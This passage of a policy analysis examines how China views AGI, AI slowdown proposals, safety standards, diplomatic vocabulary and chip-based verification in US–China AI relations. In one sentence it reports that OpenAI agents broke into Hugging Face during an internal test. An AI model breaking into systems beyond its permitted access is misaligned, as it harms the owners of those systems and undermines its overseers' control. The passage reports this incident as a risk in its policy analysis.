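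*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), delivered to a House committee in April, gives a similar account. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Chinese companies compete mainly on making models cheap to run, getting people to adopt them and building them into robots and vehicles. Alibaba, one of the largest, planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, or $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. The gap partly reflects Chinese companies' shortage of capital and American export controls on the chips they can buy, so it isn't evidence that they lack ambition.

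Evidence that China wants to build AGI has grown since. The journalist Derek Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) and found that the old certainty about China's lack of interest in AGI was weakening. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

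The Chinese state is also spending heavily on things that an AGI project would need. Chan himself describes a "Manhattan Project-like program", though it aims to make China self-sufficient in chips, which could be used in hospitals or to train a frontier model. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national investment fund.

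Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore still holds fairly well for the government but less well for the companies, several of which are pursuing AGI with far less computing power than their American rivals. The government seems mainly interested in putting AI to use, though that could change. A decision to concentrate the country's best chips in one or two laboratories would be strong evidence that its priorities had shifted.

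This difference in aims could make restraint easier, because a government that wants AI in its factories gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence. But that government may also see little reason to negotiate about something it considers remote. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the mismatch itself is dangerous, and asks whether mutual assured destruction would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of how destructive nuclear weapons were.

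### Who speaks for China?

Americans often quote a newspaper editorial or a company founder as the view of "China". These sources differ widely in how much they reveal about what the leadership will do.

| Source | Recent example | What it reveals about decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and regulations | The AI+ plan, rules on registering models | The most, because ministries and companies have to act on them |
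| Leaders' statements and Party journals | Xi on human control, an article in *Qiushi* | What officials may safely say, and sometimes where policy is heading |
| State media | Global Times, China Daily | How Beijing wants a dispute to look, especially abroad |
| Scholars | Researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua universities | Which arguments are available to officials, but rarely which ones they accept |
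| Companies | DeepSeek, Zhipu, Tencent | The companies' own aims, and little about the state's |

Officials also disagree with each other. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while Chinese officials mostly debate control against speed. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, worry that AI could weaken the Party's hold over information and social order. The economic planning and industry ministries want people to adopt AI quickly. The AI+ plan calls for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A smaller group of officials and scientists works on the dangers of frontier models, but Lee thinks it has much less power than either of the other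 two groups.

In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with hostile forces using fabricated videos to stir up unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter data management, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not slowing down AI development.

Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that after an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet this authoritative. Officials can now cite the journal when they raise the danger. But the article did not call for a slowdown either, and some readers took it as the journal's own view.

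### "Competition" and "strategic stability"

The word "competition" protects American politicians who negotiate with Beijing but causes problems for Chinese officials. Xi told Biden in November 2023 that competition between major powers could not solve either country's problems, and Beijing has long treated the term as a polite name for containment. A Chinese official who accepted it might seem to accept export controls as fair. In Washington in September, the Chinese and American presidents agreed that their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", in the wording of Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026).

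"Strategic stability", the label from the May summit, comes from nuclear policy, where it describes a balance in which neither side can gain by attacking first. The term suggests two equals, with no need for a leader. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, shows why that appeals to Chinese readers. The paper notes that Treasury Secretary Bessent kept saying America could discuss AI with China because it was ahead. Bessent also wanted to put "U.S. values" into AI rules and spread them around the world. The paper interprets this as an attempt to write the rules from a position of strength, but welcomes what it considers the first public American admission that China was a peer.

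The two governments published separate texts in September, which partly avoids the problem because each government could describe the relationship in terms that suited its own public.

Some Chinese scholars don't object to the word "competition." In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao of Tsinghua University accepts that the two countries will compete but objects to calling it a race, because that makes speed the priority and turns even precautions into grounds for suspicion. Xiao is particularly worried that a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack, and proposes managing risks separately from the competition over capabilities, beginning with a shared vocabulary and joint exercises on system failures. This is close to what Campbell and Sullivan proposed. It suits incident channels and testing, but not a mutual slowdown, because a slowdown limits capabilities.

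Deterrence has fewer obvious supporters in China. Lee finds little sign in public doctrine that the Chinese military wants restraint on AI, and a 2019 defence white paper made the use of AI in warfare a formal objective. Mutual assured AI malfunction also depends on Chinese leaders believing that an American superintelligence would leave them helpless. Sheehan told Thompson that people who work on nuclear security find that idea very hard to accept. If officials in Beijing share those doubts, they have less reason to sabotage an American project or bargain over one.

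### A slogan Beijing already uses

Common security has the opposite problem to "competition", because Beijing has adopted the phrase as its own. Xi called for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security" at a summit of Asian countries in Shanghai in 2014. He made the same words the first principle of his Global Security Initiative in 2022, and China applied them to AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

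Chinese officials could therefore endorse an American proposal for common security in AI without changing their position. They would also give nothing up, since the phrase commits nobody to numerical limits or inspections. But Chinese leaders use the phrase alongside ideas that Washington rejects. In the 2014 speech, Xi said that Asians should manage Asia's security themselves, which Americans understood as a criticism of their alliances. The 2022 initiative supports "indivisible security", a principle that Russia had cited against NATO expansion shortly before invading Ukraine.

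An American senator who hears "common security" may think of Chinese diplomacy before Olof Palme. American supporters of the doctrine would probably do better to describe the danger, such as an AI system that neither government can switch off, without naming the doctrine. Officials in both countries already take this approach when they discuss criminals and terrorists.

### Safety standards and China's existing rules

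Chinese officials would find safety standards the most familiar form of restraint. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. A 2024 technical standard requires them to prepare by writing at least 2,000 test questions and checking that at least 90 percent of the answers they sample are acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values".

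The regulator could use this system to test for more dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, without creating a new institution. It has taken a step in that direction. In The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("If AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), the French policy expert Nicolas Miailhe points out that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which appeared in September, lists loss of control as a risk. Earlier versions were guidance rather than law, so companies may not have to act on the new one yet.

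Rules on public services also don't cover some of the worst dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release. A Chinese company could have a similar accident with a model it had never offered to the public.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an agreement on "AI safety" could mean control over dangerous machines to one side and control over political speech to the other. Lee raises this concern about Xi's calls to keep AI under human control, asking "whose control?" American officials could limit the problem by agreeing only on specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself to outside computers, and leaving out content.

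Beijing has its own reasons for caution. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes a sharp rise over two years in Chinese fears that AI will put people out of work, and says the Party now also worries about public anxiety over the issue. Those fears could slow the use of AI in offices and factories, but they give the government no particular reason to limit the size of training runs.

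China also seems to regulate AI more strictly when its leaders are confident in its technology and economy. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that policy has swung between control and growth as that confidence has risen and fallen. After ChatGPT made China look backward, officials put economic stimulus first. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) introduction to the paper, they became more confident after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and promised new AI laws while urging local governments to deploy AI faster. If this pattern continues, China may relax its safety rules when its leaders think it is falling behind. American pressure that widens the gap could then make Chinese AI less safe as well as less capable.

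The race to the top seems to have spread only partly to Chinese companies. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments, though others later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier dangers but doesn't publish the results. Chorzempa says Chinese developers expect to borrow American companies' solutions to alignment and security problems. This supports Amodei's hope that published safety techniques will spread, but Chinese companies may also do less of the work themselves as a result. Lee thinks these companies usually worry most that a model will give a political answer that gets them into trouble with regulators.

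### The reaction to calls for a slowdown

Two days after Amodei's essay of 12 September, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Two days later, the paper published Qi's article, in which Chinese commentators said that Amodei's call to slow down and Speaker Johnson's refusal of a moratorium were both meant to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said the American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running."

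Amodei had given them some grounds for this. His essay asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, so that American companies would have a large enough lead to slow down safely. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that the official replies were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talked about China and only touched on pacing itself. When Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 AI company employees said in June and July that development might need to slow, Chinese media had covered it but the government had made no statement.

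That comparison suggests Beijing objected more to the chip controls than to the slowdown. It isn't conclusive, because Amodei's essay attracted far more attention than the earlier statements, and the ministry would have given some reply to a journalist's question whatever the essay said about China.

Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Much like Americans, some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Private remarks by unnamed people are weak evidence of what the Politburo will do, but better evidence that somebody in Beijing would be ready to work on a proposal if the leadership asked for one.

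Chinese news sites have also published calls for a slowdown. Miailhe told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that the world has to slow the race, and that China and the United States would both have to keep to agreed limits because nobody will slow down alone. A Communist Youth League news site republished the interview on 27 October, six weeks after the attacks on Amodei. Miailhe made much the same argument as Amodei about the need for time, but did not call for holding China back.

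American rhetoric can make it harder for people in China to argue for restraint. America's AI Action Plan opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that this line had undercut people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

### Why a freeze looks worse from behind

The most serious Chinese objection is that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing technological advantages. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan, raised it in the Global Times article by Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Goldstein and Salib expect the same objection.

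How a freeze affects the country that is behind depends on how far behind it would be without one. In a hypothetical case, China is six months behind and a freeze would keep it there. If its leaders expect to be only three months behind in two years without a freeze, freezing would leave China three months further behind. If they expect chip controls to leave it a year behind, freezing would leave it six months closer.

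Chinese commentators currently sound more like the first group. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Chan told Congress that Chinese-made chips had 41 percent of the domestic market in 2025, and that Chinese manufacturers hope to increase output of advanced chips fivefold within two years. November's restrictions on renting American chips abroad could make Beijing less optimistic and so make a freeze more attractive, as could Goldstein and Salib's threat of trade restrictions. But each new restriction also supports the Global Times's claim that talk of restraint is really about containment.

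China has faced this choice before with nuclear weapons. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted it to join arms control talks with Russia. China had a few hundred warheads, while the United States and Russia had thousands each. Fu Cong, a senior Chinese arms control official, said China would happily take part once the United States came down to China's level. Yet in 1996 China had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, when it had carried out only 45 and the United States more than 1,000. China has announced no tests since.

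The test ban differed from the 2020 proposal in ways that could help with AI. It set the same rule for everyone, and China had time to finish a last series of tests before signing. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that China's leaders also didn't want to be blamed for blocking a treaty that most of the world supported.

An AI agreement could copy the first two features by setting a common ceiling somewhat above the best current American models, preferably with an expiry date. It would also help if the two countries jointly defined which capabilities are dangerous. If Washington alone decided, Beijing would suspect it of choosing the ones China was about to acquire.

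Chips are the most obvious thing for Washington to offer in return, but Beijing may want them less than Americans assume. By May the United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered none. The Fudan paper attributes this to two conditions of the sales. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access, and the American government would take a share of the revenue. The paper also argues that China is unlikely to build essential infrastructure on a supply that Washington can cut off. An offer of chips would therefore be worth more to Beijing if it covered several years and Washington could not easily withdraw it.

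The fear of tampering also affects verification. Many proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely on chips that report their location or activity. An American-made chip that reported on its Chinese owner would be close to what Beijing already suspects the H200 is. Chinese officials might accept such a chip if their own engineers had helped design it and could take it apart.
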